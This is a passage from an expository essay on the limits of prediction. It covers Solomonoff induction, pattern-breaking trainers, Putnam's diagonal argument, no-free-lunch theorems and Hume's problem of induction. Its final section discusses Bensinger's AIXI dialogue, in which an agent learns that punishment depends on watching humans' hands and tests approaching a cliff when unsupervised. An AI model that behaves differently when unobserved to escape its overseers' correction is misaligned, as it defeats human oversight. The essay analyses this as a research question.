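The bound on the average compares predictors over a list of possible trainers. A different limit applies when the cause of the next symbol is statistically independent of the earlier symbols, meaning that the cause's probabilities are the same whatever those symbols were.

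*Predictability, complexity and learning* distinguishes two probability distributions for the future. One applies in the absence of any other knowledge, and the other is conditional on the past data. The past is useful for prediction only to the extent that the two differ. If the next cause is independent of the record, then

P(next symbol | past) = P(next symbol),

and the best forecast is the same after every record.

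The trainer who draws balls from a bag is such a case if the observer knows what the bag contains. The chance of a 0 is 1/100 after a thousand 1s, and it is 1/100 immediately after another 0. If the true chance is q and a predictor says r, its expected loss is

−q log₂ r − (1 − q) log₂(1 − r),

which is lowest when r equals q. No function of the earlier symbols can therefore have an expected loss below about 0.08 bits per symbol here. An assistant who sees each ball before the trainer sends the symbol loses nothing.

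The number in the envelope is not independent of the data in this sense, because every 1 rules out one possible number. A 1 gives no other information about the number, so if the trainer drew it with equal chances from 1 to 1,024, the numbers that remain are still equally likely. An observer who doesn't know what is in the bag can also learn from the record, since the share of 0s is evidence about the share of black balls. The draws are independent of one another only once the contents of the bag are fixed.

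### Lucky predictions

The two-trainers argument allows that somebody may announce that the break will come at step 1,000 and turn out to be right. For every sequence, some predictor gets every symbol right, namely the one that recites that sequence. If 1,024 people each name a different step from 1 to 1,024, and the break comes at one of those steps, one of them is certain to be right.

A small example from Sterkenburg and Grünwald shows how little a single success proves. Every morning for three days, someone predicts whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, using only the results of the previous days. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible algorithms. Each algorithm is right on all three days in exactly one history, even the perverse ones that always predict a change. To show that a person has a method for foreseeing breaks, one would have to test the same method on other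 trainers, where the limit of log₂ N bits applies.

### Fair coins

Now suppose Anna and Ben each toss a fair coin to choose the next symbol. Anna's coin gives a 1 and Ben's gives a 0. A predictor that gives each symbol a probability of 1/2 loses 1 bit on each toss, yet its forecast is correct both times. So a predictor can give the right probability for both, even though the two-trainers argument shows that it can't name the next symbol for both.

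If the trainer tosses a fair coin at every step, M's probability for a 0 converges to 1/2 with probability 1. Exceptions are possible but very improbable. For example, a fair coin gives 1,000 consecutive 1s with probability 2^−1000. After such a run, M would assign a high probability to another 1, although the right probability would still be 1/2.

When M predicts a fair coin, it can accept a losing bet very many times, but with probability 1 it does so only finitely often. Readers of a forum post, *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction*, disagreed about how well M copes with coins, and one commenter imagined offering it a bet at every toss that wins 1 point on heads and loses 1.000001 points on tails. The commenter suspected that a predictor that accepts whenever it expects to gain would accept infinitely often. But the bet looks favourable only when the predictor's probability for heads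 is above 0.50000025, and by the convergence theorem, M is that far from 1/2 only finitely many times, with probability 1. If K(μ) + c is 100 bits, the theorem guarantees only that the expected number of such mistakes is below about 550 trillion.

### If the trainer's body is a computable process

A better objection is that the tired trainer's hand slips because of the state of muscles and nerves, which obey physical laws. If a program could simulate the trainer's whole body, the sequence, including the slip, would be computable, and M's total loss on it would be finite. According to *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction*, if the whole observable universe is a large but finite computer, M will be wrong only a limited number of times and always right after that. Sterkenburg thinks the general assumption that nature is computable is hard to evaluate.

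Even if the assumption is true, M's loss can be as large as the length of the program, which must contain both the laws and the body's starting state. One commenter on the post accepted that even true random numbers could fit the assumption, provided the universe uses only finitely many. One can then treat them as a look-up table built into the laws of physics, but the table makes the program longer.

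An observer may learn very little about the starting state from a run of 1s. Suppose a simplified trainer has a starting state of 100 bits (a real body would need far more), with all 2^100 states equally likely, and the observer knows the laws exactly and can compute anything. In nine tenths of these states, the trainer begins with 1,000 1s. Seeing that run rules out the other tenth, which gives the observer 0.15 bits of information and leaves 99.85 bits unknown. The remaining states all produce the same run, so the observer can't tell which is the real one. If one in a hundred of them leads to a slip at the next step, the right probability for a 0 is 1/100, and no amount of simulation can improve on it.

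The same goes for the coin toss that Rathmanner and Hutter discuss, because a list of earlier tosses does not contain the starting conditions of the next one.

M can fail to predict an early break without violating its guarantee, because a loss of 10 or 20 bits is only a tiny part of the total loss the guarantee allows.

Simulating the trainer's physics doesn't improve the guarantee for a single break. A program that contains the number 1,000 needs about 17 bits plus a constant, which is much shorter than any simulation of a human body. Simulation could give a better bound only for a trainer who slips many times, because each slip is further evidence about the starting state. On an endless computable sequence, M would eventually incur nearly all of its total loss. But a human trainer sends only finitely many symbols, so another commenter objected that the input would run out before the predictor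 had gathered enough data.

Physics may also involve real chance, in which case the slip isn't computable. If the probabilities are computable, M's predictions still converge to them, as they do with the coin, but the slip itself remains a matter of chance.

### Whether M is at fault

The limit applies to every predictor with the same data, so missing a break doesn't by itself show that M is a poor predictor. The regret bound implies that no computable predictor can do better than M by more than a fixed number of bits.

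One rival predictor puts all its probability on a break at step 1,000. If the break comes there, the rival's loss up to that point is zero, while M's is at most about 17 bits plus a constant. Those 17 bits encode the number 1,000 in the rival's program. The rival's advantage comes from that number, which its designer put in before the first symbol arrived. If the trainer breaks the pattern at step 999 instead, the rival's loss is infinite and M's is still finite.

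But a fixed number of bits can be large. A rival whose program contains a long and accurate description of one trainer's habits might do thousands of bits better than M with that trainer. The choice of universal machine also matters, as the machine with a one-bit code for the break shows. One can reasonably criticise M for a badly chosen machine or for being uncomputable, but not for failing to tell Anna from Ben.

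### Hume's problem of induction

The two-trainers argument resembles the problem of induction that David Hume published in 1739, but it reaches a different conclusion. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* sets out Hume's argument in steps. The argument concerns inferences of the form "all observed instances of A have been B, so the next instance of A will be B". Hume held that such an inference relies on a principle of uniformity, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. He then asked what kinds of argument could support this principle and found only two.

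- A demonstrative argument proves things whose denial is a contradiction. But there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature will change.
- A probable argument draws on experience. But every such argument already assumes that the future will resemble the past, so it would be circular.

In Henderson's reconstruction, it follows that no argument supports the principle, so the inference is not justified. She adds that some recent commentators think Hume drew the weaker conclusion that reasoning doesn't produce the inference.

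The two-trainers argument and Hume's share the idea that the same past is compatible with different futures. But Hume asked what justifies any expectation about the next symbol, while the two-trainers argument is about how accurate an expectation can be, justified or not.

Each problem can arise without the other. Suppose Hume's problem is solved, and an observer knows that the trainer drew the step of the break from 1 to 1,024 with equal chances. The observer is justified in giving each step a probability of 1/1,024, but the break will still add 10 bits to the observer's loss. Now suppose the observer can see everything that fixes the next symbol, including the paper in the envelope and the state of the trainer's hand. If the laws of nature stay the same, trainers who look identical to this observer will act identically. Hume's problem remains, because the observer still needs a reason to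 think that the laws will stay the same.

Henderson also mentions a possible way around the demonstrative half of Hume's argument. Even if we can't prove that the next piece of bread will nourish, we might be able to prove that it probably will. The two-trainers argument leaves the same possibility open, since a predictor could still give the right probability.

### No-free-lunch theorems

People often summarise the no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning as "all learning algorithms are equally good". *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an exact version. Each item in a finite set has one of k labels, and an algorithm sees the labels of some items and guesses the rest. If every possible labelling has equal weight, every algorithm gets on average a fraction (k − 1)/k of the unseen labels wrong, which is half when there are two labels.

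The proof depends on the equal weights, which make every label equally likely for an unseen item, whatever the algorithm has seen. In the oatmeal example, each of the 128 algorithms makes no errors in one of the eight histories, one error in each of three, two errors in each of another three and three errors in the last, so its average error rate is 1/2.

Giving every possible sequence equal weight is a strong assumption. Lattimore and Hutter remark that, under equal weights, a sky that has been blue for 1,000 years is just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe the assumption as a worst case for learning and argue that David Wolpert, who proved some of the best-known no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s, never justified it.

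The two-trainers argument works without equal weights, and the limit on foreseeing breaks holds even when some algorithms are clearly better than others. If the only possible sequences are the 1,024 that consist of 1,023 1s and a single 0, a predictor that always guesses 0 makes 1,023 errors on each. One that always guesses 1 is far better, but it still makes one error on each sequence, at the break.

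Lattimore and Hutter show that the universal prior is also exempt from the no-free-lunch theorem. If one weights the labellings by a rescaled version of M, and there are enough items, some algorithm gets fewer than half of the unseen labels wrong on average. The algorithm in their proof guesses 1 for every remaining item when all the labels it has seen are 1s, so its advantage comes from predicting that an unbroken run will continue. They call this result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be tiny.

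Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a more modest no-free-lunch statement that doesn't rely on the equal weights. For every algorithm that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well. Anna and Ben are a one-step example, because a predictor that guesses 1 fails with Ben and one that guesses 0 succeeds. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that every learning algorithm needs assumptions, and that its user should choose them to suit the problem. Good assumptions can improve the probability that a predictor gives to a break, but the predictor still can't distinguish between two trainers who both fit the assumptions and have sent the same symbols.

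A classifier can sometimes avoid this problem by learning from a random sample. Lattimore and Hutter describe a learner that always picks the simplest labelling that fits its data. It has to label the sixteen four-digit binary strings from 0000 to 1111, and the correct label is the first digit. If it sees only the first eight strings, all labelled 0, it will probably label the other eight 0 too and get them all wrong. If a coin toss decides whether it sees each label, it will very likely find the right rule, because the sample then includes strings from both halves of the list. The trainer's predictor receives its symbols in order and can't sample the steps still to come.

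## Trainers who choose against the predictor, and sequences no program produces

A trainer can also defeat a predictor without any hidden cause. Suppose the trainer has a copy of the predictor's program, runs it before each step, and sends whichever symbol the program gives the lower probability. The symbols already sent then determine the next one, but the predictor still fails because of a limit on what programs can compute.

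### Putnam's diagonal argument

Hilary Putnam published this argument in 1963 as a criticism of Rudolf Carnap, whose inductive logic he took to be a search for a universal method of prediction. Putnam set two conditions for such a method. It should eventually pick up every computable pattern, and it should be computable itself, because otherwise nobody could use it. His proof that no method meets both conditions was rather involved, but Sterkenburg gives a version only a few lines long.

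1. Take any computable predictor.
2. At each step, the trainer runs it on the symbols sent so far and sends a symbol to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2. There is always such a symbol, because the two probabilities add up to 1.
3. The trainer is following a program, so the whole sequence is computable.
4. The predictor's probability for the symbol that comes next never rises above 1/2. It loses at least 1 bit at every step and never learns the sequence.

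A trainer can easily choose against Laplace's rule. After t symbols, of which s are 1s, the rule gives a probability of (s + 1)/(t + 2) that the next symbol is 1. In the table, the trainer sends 0 when the rule gives both symbols the same probability.

| Symbols so far | Probability of a 1 | Trainer sends | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
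| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 | 1.22 |

When a sequence alternates between 0 and 1 forever, the probabilities from Laplace's rule settle near 1/2, because the rule counts the symbols but ignores their order. That is the correct share of 1s, but the rule's total loss after a million symbols is just over a million bits. The total loss of Solomonoff's predictor M never exceeds the length in bits of the program "write 01 forever".

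The same approach can produce a trainer who breaks patterns. Suppose the trainer sends 1s until Laplace's rule gives another 1 a probability of at least 90%, and then sends a 0. The first 0 comes at step 9 and the others at steps 19, 29, 39 and so on. Each 0 adds 3.32 bits to the rule's loss. The rule's predictions never adjust to the regular spacing, although a person looking at the record would soon notice it.

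The proof needs a small change when probabilities have endless decimals, because a program can't always tell whether such a number is exactly 1/2. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, let the trainer send any symbol whose probability at step n is below 1/2 · (1 + 1/n²). The predictor then still loses at least n − 2 bits over n steps.

A trainer who chooses against the predictor needs the predictor's program and enough computing power to run it. Gilboa and Samuelson found it odd to imagine the world simulating an agent's reasoning, but a human opponent in a game might well try to do so.

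### Powerful predictors have to be complex

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) studies programs that predict the next symbol and always finish. He gives them unlimited time, memory and data, and counts a sequence as learned if every guess is right from some step on. Even so, for each program, there is a computable sequence on which every guess is wrong, because a trainer can send the opposite of each guess. A predictor that tosses a fair coin the trainer can't see is right half the time on average, but Legg shows that no computable way of randomising does noticeably better on every computable sequence.

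The trainer's program is the predictor's program plus a fixed instruction to send the opposite of each prediction. The sequence is therefore at most a constant number of bits more complex than the predictor. If the predictor's program is a million bits long, M loses at most a million bits plus a constant over the entire sequence, while the predictor is wrong at every step.

Some simple predictors can learn very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that starts with a million patternless symbols and continues with 0s. But no simple predictor can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity. If a predictor learns all sequences with complexity up to n bits, the sequence that defeats it must have complexity above n. That sequence is at most a constant more complex than the predictor, so the predictor's complexity is at least n minus a constant.

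A predictor not much larger than n bits can eventually predict every endless sequence written by a program of up to n bits. It stores h, the number of such programs that write endless sequences, which takes about n + 2 log₂ n bits. After seeing k symbols, it runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until h of them have written k + 1 symbols. It then predicts the next symbol using the first of these h programs, in a fixed order, that matches the data so far. Programs that eventually stop writing can cause wrong predictions early on, but they drop out as the sequence grows.

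Beyond some point, nobody can prove which value of h is correct. Legg shows that for every consistent system of axioms, there is a limit on n above which the system can't prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n. If the system could prove this for a large n, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one, then output the predictor. The program needs only some fixed instructions and the number n, which together take far fewer than n bits to write down when n is large. The predictor would then have a short description, which contradicts the previous result.

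Legg puts the limit at around 1,000 bits for reasonable systems of axioms, about as much information as 125 characters of ordinary text. He concludes that we can't use mathematics to discover extremely powerful predictors, even though we can prove that they exist. Narrower guarantees, such as the one for a predictor that always guesses 1, are still easy to prove.

Legg also shows that the sequences that require complex predictors are extremely slow to compute. One fairly short program learns every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute once n is large enough. After n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and follows the first that agrees with the data. After 50 symbols this takes up to about 5 × 10^30 steps, so nobody could use it, but a trainer who wanted to defeat it by simulating it would have to do the same work. Practical trainers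 who follow a program can therefore use Putnam's method only against predictors they have the resources to simulate.

These results also apply to agents that learn from rewards, because such agents have to predict their rewards. A computable substitute for AIXI would need to be complex to cope with every environment up to a high level of complexity.

### Why the argument does not defeat M

Putnam's trainer can't run M, because M is not computable. The argument is one way to prove this. If a program could compute M's predictions, the trainer could use it to send a computable sequence on which M lost about 1 bit at every step. That is impossible, because M's total loss on any computable sequence is finite.

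Levin's version of the theory seems to offer a compromise, since a program can approximate M(x) from below. This program runs more and more candidate programs for longer and longer, adding the weight of each one that writes x, so its estimates never fall. M might therefore count as a usable method in a weaker sense.

A prediction, however, is M(x1) divided by M(x), and since the estimates of both rise as the search continues, their ratio can rise or fall. Suppose the programs found so far give 111 a weight of 8/16 and 1111 a weight of 7/16. The estimated probability of another 1 is 7/8. If the search then finds a new program with weight 2/16 that has output only 111 so far, the estimate drops to 7/10. If that program then outputs another 1, the estimate rises to 9/10.

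Sterkenburg proves that no program could avoid such reversals. Suppose a program could approximate M's predictions with estimates that never fall. A trainer could use it to estimate, in parallel, the probability of another 1 after no 1s, after one 1, after two 1s and so on, until some estimate exceeded 1/2. The search would succeed because M learns the sequence "always 1". The trainer would send that number of 1s followed by a 0, then start a new search from the longer record.

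Since the estimates never fall, M's true probability for a 1 would be above 1/2 every time the trainer sent a 0. M would lose more than 1 bit at each of infinitely many 0s. But the trainer followed a program, so the sequence would be computable and M's total loss would be finite. The supposed approximation therefore can't exist. Leike and Hutter had already proved this in 2015 with a longer proof.

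A program can still approximate the right prediction in a weaker sense, by producing estimates that eventually settle on it. But the estimates may move up and down on the way, and no general procedure can tell how close they are. A trainer who acted on them might send a 0 because of a high estimate that later turned out to be wrong.

### A trainer who can compute M's predictions

A trainer could play Putnam's game against M with a device that correctly determines whether any given program finishes. No program can do what this device does, but the trainer could use it to work out M's predictions as accurately as needed. If the trainer always sent the less likely symbol, a guesser who followed M would be wrong at every step, apart from ties. This doesn't contradict M's guarantee, because the resulting sequence isn't computable.

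M's log loss would still be modest. M would lose at least 1 bit per symbol, but a fair-coin predictor loses exactly n bits on any n symbols, and by dominance M's total loss exceeds that by at most a constant, whatever trainer chooses the symbols.

Hutter and Muchnik show that a sequence of this kind passes every statistical test for a fair coin that a program could carry out. It would look like coin tosses to an observer who didn't know about the device, and no computable predictor could do better than 1 bit per symbol by more than a fixed total number of bits.

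A stronger predictor could learn the sequence by averaging over all programs with access to the same device. But a trainer with a still more powerful device could defeat that predictor, and Sterkenburg notes that the same thing happens at every further level.

### Whether a universal method exists

Sterkenburg concludes that "there can be no universal prediction method". He considers several ways of resisting this.

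The most promising approach is to require only that a method do nearly as well as any other possible method. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended induction similarly, arguing that it succeeds whenever success is possible. Solomonoff's predictor M seems to meet this standard, because its loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant. But M is not itself computable, so it isn't a possible method if only computable methods count. Widening the class to include everything a program can approximate from below doesn't help, because M's predictions can't be approximated that way.

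Putnam's trainer can defeat a predictor that uses rough estimates of M if a program decides when to stop the calculation, because the whole procedure is then computable. If no program can decide when to stop, a computer can't carry out the procedure.

One could also give up on computability and value M only for learning every computable pattern. Sterkenburg replies that a weighted average of all computable measures does this too. That average is a true measure with no missing probability, and the assumption behind it, that a computable measure generates the data, seems more natural. A final defence is that M is the best compromise between Putnam's two conditions, but Sterkenburg answers that M could equally be said to fail both.

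### M as an ideal

Solomonoff instead treated M as a "gold standard" for methods that people can use. Sterkenburg compares this with philosophical work on ideal rationality, which sets norms that people can approach but never fully meet. A predictor can approach M by limiting the length and running time of the programs in the sum. As these limits increase, its predictions tend to M's. On this view, much of the progress in machine learning might amount to better approximations of M.

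He doubts that this description is informative. For any computable predictor, one can design a universal machine on which only that predictor runs within the chosen limits, so every computable predictor counts as an approximation of some version of M. The ideal also gives little practical guidance. It doesn't specify which version of M to approximate or which approximations work better in the short run, and any computable approximation loses the guarantee that made M attractive. In his view, the remaining advice is roughly to include as many hypotheses as possible.

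Legg's work gives defenders of the ideal a better case than this suggests. His short predictor, which runs all programs within growing limits, is very similar to an approximation of M, and it learns every sequence that anyone could generate in a reasonable time. So an approximation can lack M's full guarantee but keep nearly all of the part that could matter in practice. But the predictor is far too slow to use, and it is guaranteed only to be right eventually. If a trainer breaks a pattern once, at step 1,001, neither M nor its approximations offer any guarantee about that step.

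### Random sequences on which M fails to converge

M's predictions for the tosses of a fair coin converge to 1/2 except on some sequences, such as one where the coin happens to land on 1 forever. Researchers hoped that every exception would be visibly odd in a similar way.

In 1966, Per Martin-Löf gave a definition of randomness that makes this hope precise. A sequence is random relative to a measure if it passes every test a program could carry out, for example that the share of 1s approaches the right value. Equivalently, M's probability for the first n symbols never exceeds the measure's by more than some fixed factor, however large n is. The random sequences together have probability 1. M's convergence on all of them was natural to expect, and the literature contained a proof of it, but Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes the unexpected discovery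 of a loophole in the proof.

Hutter and Muchnik then built a universal prior and a random sequence on which the prior fails to converge to 1/2. The sequence comes from a trainer much like the one with the device. They add a hypothesis that spreads its probability evenly over the sequences that come before it in dictionary order. When the trainer's next two symbols are 0 and 1, the hypothesis predicts the 0 with certainty, because a sequence with a 1 there would come later.

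Their prior gives this hypothesis 8/9 of the weight and an ordinary universal prior the other 1/9. It is still universal, but at those steps it gives the 0 a probability of at least 2/3. Such steps recur as a fixed share of the sequence, so the prior's predictions never converge to 1/2. The prior does better than a fair-coin predictor at these steps, because the next bit is in fact 0. It must lose almost all of this advantage elsewhere, since on a random sequence no universal prior can beat the right measure by more than a fixed number of bits.

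This result left open whether a better choice of machine would avoid the problem. Lattimore and Hutter showed in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture* that it would not, because no universal mixture converges on all random sequences.

Saarinen's master's thesis, *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (2025), extends both kinds of failure from the fair coin to any computable measure that always keeps the probability of each symbol above some fixed positive number. One example is drawing from a bag with one black ball in a hundred, where the probability of a 0 is always 1/100. To choose against the predictor in this setting, the trainer sends a 0 whenever M gives the resulting string no more probability than the true measure does, and otherwise sends a 1.

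In the result about every universal mixture, M fails because some of its probability is missing. M includes a hypothesis that copies M along the trainer's sequence but gives no probability to a 1 at the steps where the trainer sends a 0. The hypothesis gives every symbol the trainer sends the same probability as M does, so its weight never changes. At each step where the trainer sends a 0, some of M's probability is missing, and the missing share never shrinks to zero.

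Saarinen calls such sequences adversarial because they look designed to make M fail. He suggests judging a method by whether it does about as well as any other on a wide range of practical tasks, and thinks M might meet this standard where nobody is trying to trick the learner. The suggestion is reasonable but informal, and he supports it with conjectures he hasn't tested.

A trainer who chooses by tossing coins or drawing balls has probability zero of sending one of these exceptional sequences. To send one on purpose, a trainer would need to know M's probabilities, which no program can compute. These failures therefore matter more for the theory than for predicting an ordinary trainer.

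Hutter and Muchnik also strengthen Sterkenburg's case for the plain average of all computable measures. They prove that this average does converge on every random sequence, as does a related predictor that a program can approximate from below. Neither is universal in Levin's sense. Their bound on how quickly the average converges on individual sequences is much weaker than the bound on M's expected error, and they could not establish any speed of convergence for the related predictor.

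### Trainers who mix rule and whim

A trainer might follow a rule at some steps and choose freely at others. Suppose the trainer picks any symbol at each odd step and repeats it at the next, as in 11 00 00 11 00. If no computable measure describes the free choices, M's convergence theorem doesn't apply to any part of the sequence, including the repeated symbols. Hutter remarked that any child would soon learn to predict the repeats, but for years nobody knew whether M would.

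Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, found that whether M learns a pattern covering only some steps of a sequence depends on normalisation, Solomonoff's rescaling of M so that its probabilities for the next symbol sum to 1. A computable rule may name the next symbol at some steps and abstain at others. If the rule is right every time it names a symbol, normalised M's probability for the right symbol tends to 1 at those steps, even if the other steps follow no pattern.

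The proof resembles the calculation for a break after n 1s. If a program's output breaks the rule, another program can detect the first break and stop there. Every program that breaks the rule at a given step thus becomes a self-delimiting description of the string up to that step, so M's weight for the break is about 2^−K, where K is the complexity of the whole string so far. A theorem by Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky shows that, along any infinite sequence, this weight becomes negligible compared with M's weight for the string itself.

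Without rescaling, M can fail to converge even on the repeated symbols, because a trainer can make M assign a probability near 1 to the sequence ending at the next step. The trainer picks a number n and watches the rising estimates of M. Whenever the weight of one continuation exceeds 2^−n, the trainer sends the other symbol. Each such choice uses up at least 2^−n of M's weight, so the trainer can make only finitely many. The trainer eventually stops at a string whose two continuations have a combined weight of at most 2 · 2^−n. But a short program can carry out the same procedure, so the string itself has a weight of at least about 2^−K(n), which is far more than the combined weight of its continuations when n is large. Lattimore and colleagues join such strings into an endless sequence, with n growing, and then repeat each symbol.

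This failure matters little to someone who only needs to guess the next symbol. Rescaling divides both probabilities by the same number, so it doesn't change which is higher. If M gives the repeat 0.3 and the other symbol 0.001, the rescaled probability of the repeat is about 0.997. Choosing the symbol with the higher probability under plain M therefore also eventually predicts the repeats correctly, but M's probabilities for them can stay too low. The result gives some support to Solomonoff's preference for the rescaled version. The rescaled predictions are also no harder to approximate than M's own.

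The same theorem applies to learning from labelled examples. The free symbols could encode pictures of handwritten characters, and the other symbols could encode the correct labels. The labels may follow a fairly simple rule even if nothing computable describes which pictures come next.

The guarantee still holds after a few breaks in the rule. If the trainer sends the wrong repeat at step 1,000, another computable rule makes the same predictions as the original but abstains at that step. That rule is never wrong, so normalised M still learns the repeats after the slip. It cannot predict the slip itself, and the theorem doesn't limit how many other errors it makes before learning the repeats. Lattimore and colleagues hoped that the rule's complexity might limit the total error, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov's example of the sunrise and the black box shows that it cannot.

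The problem is harder if the trainer never stops slipping. A trainer might repeat each odd-numbered symbol only 99% of the time. If a fair coin determines the odd-numbered symbols, a computable measure describes the whole sequence, and the ordinary convergence theorem applies. But if those symbols follow no computable measure, neither theorem covers the case. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether normalised M would learn to give the repeat a probability of 99%.

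## What can be learned about breaks from their rate, their traces and their aftermath

When a trainer breaks a pattern many times, the sequence shows how often the breaks happen. Suppose a trainer sends 1s, but at each step there is a fixed 1/100 chance that it breaks the pattern by sending a 0 instead. A predictor can learn the 1/100 rate from the sequence, but not which steps the breaks will fall on.

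### Learning the rate

The simplest way to learn the rate of breaks is to count them. After 10,000 symbols with 100 breaks, Laplace's rule gives a 0 a chance of 101/10,002, or about 1%. A predictor given the rate from the start would lose about 808 bits on those symbols, or 0.08 bits per step. Laplace's rule loses about 817 bits, so having to learn the rate adds about 9 bits. This extra loss grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, while the 808 bits grow in proportion to the number of steps. Because the breaks are independent of the record, no predictor with the same data can avoid the 808 bits on average. M also learns the rate, by the convergence theorem.

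A run without breaks still limits how high the rate of breaks could plausibly be. If the chance of a break is 1% at every step, the probability of 300 steps without one is about 5%. After 1,000 unbroken steps, any fixed rate above 0.3% is implausible by the same reasoning. This reasoning doesn't apply if the rate isn't fixed, as when a trainer chooses the step of the break in advance and seals its number in an envelope. The chance of a break may then be zero for 999 steps and certain at the next.

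*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* and an earlier version, *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, concern the errors a predictor makes after part of a sequence has arrived. Roughly, the complexity of the source given the symbols already seen limits these errors. If a trainer repeats a patternless block of a million symbols forever, M may lose about a million bits on the first block, but the bound on later losses is then small. If a sequence of 1s instead breaks once at a distant step, the first thousand 1s contain almost no information about which step that is, so the bound on future losses is still about as large as it was at the start.

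### What a sign of the cause is worth

An observer may be able to see more than the symbols. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, measure the benefit of extra information by how much it lowers the expected loss of the best predictor. Let X be the next symbol, W the record so far and S a sign that the observer sees before X arrives. Under log loss, the benefit is the conditional mutual information:

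I(X; S | W) = H(X | W) − H(X | W, S)

H(X | W) is the lowest expected loss for a predictor that sees only the record, and H(X | W, S) is the lowest for one that also sees the sign.

Suppose the trainer's hand moves towards the 0 key before 90% of breaks, but also before 5% of other steps. If 1% of steps are breaks, the expected counts over 10,000 steps are as follows.

| | Hand moves | Hand stays still | Total |
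|---|---|---|---|
| Break | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No break | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

A hand movement raises the chance of a break from 1% to about 15% (90/585). If the hand stays still, the chance falls to about 0.1% (10/9,415).

The best predictor's expected loss is 0.619 bits after a movement of the hand and 0.012 bits otherwise. Weighted by how often each happens, this comes to 0.048 bits per step, compared with 0.081 for a predictor given only the symbols. Observing the hand therefore reduces the average loss by about 0.033 bits per step, but it can increase the loss at a particular break. The loss at a break is 6.6 bits when only the symbols are observed. When the hand is observed too, the loss is 2.7 bits if the break follows a movement and 9.9 bits if it doesn't.

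Watching the hand doesn't help an observer guess the next symbol. Even after the hand moves, a 1 is more likely than a 0, so the best guess is always 1. A movement would change that guess only if the hand moved before fewer than about 0.9% of the other steps.

Jiao and colleagues looked for a reason to prefer one way of scoring over another. They require that a sign's benefit not increase when one replaces the outcome with a summary that keeps everything relevant to the sign. If there are at least three possible outcomes, only mutual information meets this requirement, apart from a choice of units. With two outcomes, counting errors also meets it. So for a sequence of 0s and 1s, we can't use this argument to decide whether the hand is worth 0.033 bits per step or nothing.

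The observer can learn what the movement means by counting breaks separately after movements and after stillness. Learning two rates takes about 15 bits over 10,000 steps, compared with 9 for one rate, but seeing the hand move saves about 332 bits over the same period. One can give M this information by encoding the movements in the sequence. Hutter also suggests putting extra information on a separate input tape that every program can read.

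A sign can help predict a break without causing it. Jiao and colleagues discuss the economist Clive Granger's test, under which one process causes another if its past improves predictions that already use all other available information. The hand's movement passes this test if the only other information is the record of symbols. It might fail if the observer could also measure the trainer's fatigue, since fatigue could explain both the movement and the break.

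### The value of a sign for a single break

An average over many steps is less useful when a trainer breaks a pattern only once. For that case, Kolmogorov's definition of information, which appears in *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010), measures what a sign contributes to describing one particular step. If the break comes at step n, the sign is worth

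K(n) − K(n | sign)

bits, where K(n | sign) is the length of the shortest program that outputs n when it can read the sign.

Suppose a break occurs at step n, where n is close to a million and has no short description, so K(n) is about 29 bits. A page in the trainer's diary narrows the break to a range of 256 steps. A program that can read the page needs only 8 more bits to pick out the step, so the page saves about 21 bits, ignoring constants.

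If every program can read the sign, the formula for M's chance of a break after n 1s still holds with K(n | sign) in place of K(n). The page therefore multiplies M's probability of a break at that step by about two million, up to a constant factor.

*Algorithmic information theory* (2008) reports that the expected value of Kolmogorov's measure is close to the mutual information, but the two can differ in a single case. When a break occurs without a hand movement, an observer of the hand needs 3.2 more bits to encode it than an observer of the symbols alone. By contrast, K(n | sign) can't exceed K(n) by more than a constant, because a program can produce n without using the sign. The difference arises because a predictor must set its probabilities before the symbol arrives, while K(n | sign) describes a step that is already known.

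### What AIXI could learn from the trainer's hands

*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) considers a similar sign in a dialogue between Rob, who voices criticisms of AIXI by Bensinger and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Xia, a fictional defender of the model. Xia proposes that humans keep AIXI away from cliffs by pressing a punishment button as it approaches the edge. Rob objects that AIXI would notice the humans' hands getting close to the button whenever it was about to be punished. It would correctly suspect that without the hands there would be no punishment, and "a good Bayesian would test that hypothesis". Given the chance, AIXI would find that it could approach the edge unsupervised without being punished.

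Here AIXI learns from a trace of the trainer's behaviour and uses it to predict a change in the pattern of rewards. Later in *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob says that with enough data about the pattern behind the button-pushing, AIXI would also learn about the humans who push the button.

The inference is plausible, but the training data may not show whether it is correct. Suppose hands are always near the button when AIXI approaches a cliff. A program that punishes every approach and a program that punishes an approach only when hands are present both fit the whole history. Their relative weight depends on their lengths until AIXI approaches a cliff when no hands are near the button.

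AIXI also wouldn't always run the test, because it explores only when that raises its expected reward. Suppose it assigns a 10% probability to the hypothesis that punishment requires hands. If the hypothesis is true, the cliff edge offers an extra reward of 1 in every remaining cycle. If it is false, AIXI receives a single punishment of 100. The expected gain exceeds the expected loss only if more than 900 cycles remain. AIXI might never run the test if it expected the punishment to last forever.

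### Hidden states inside a hypothesis

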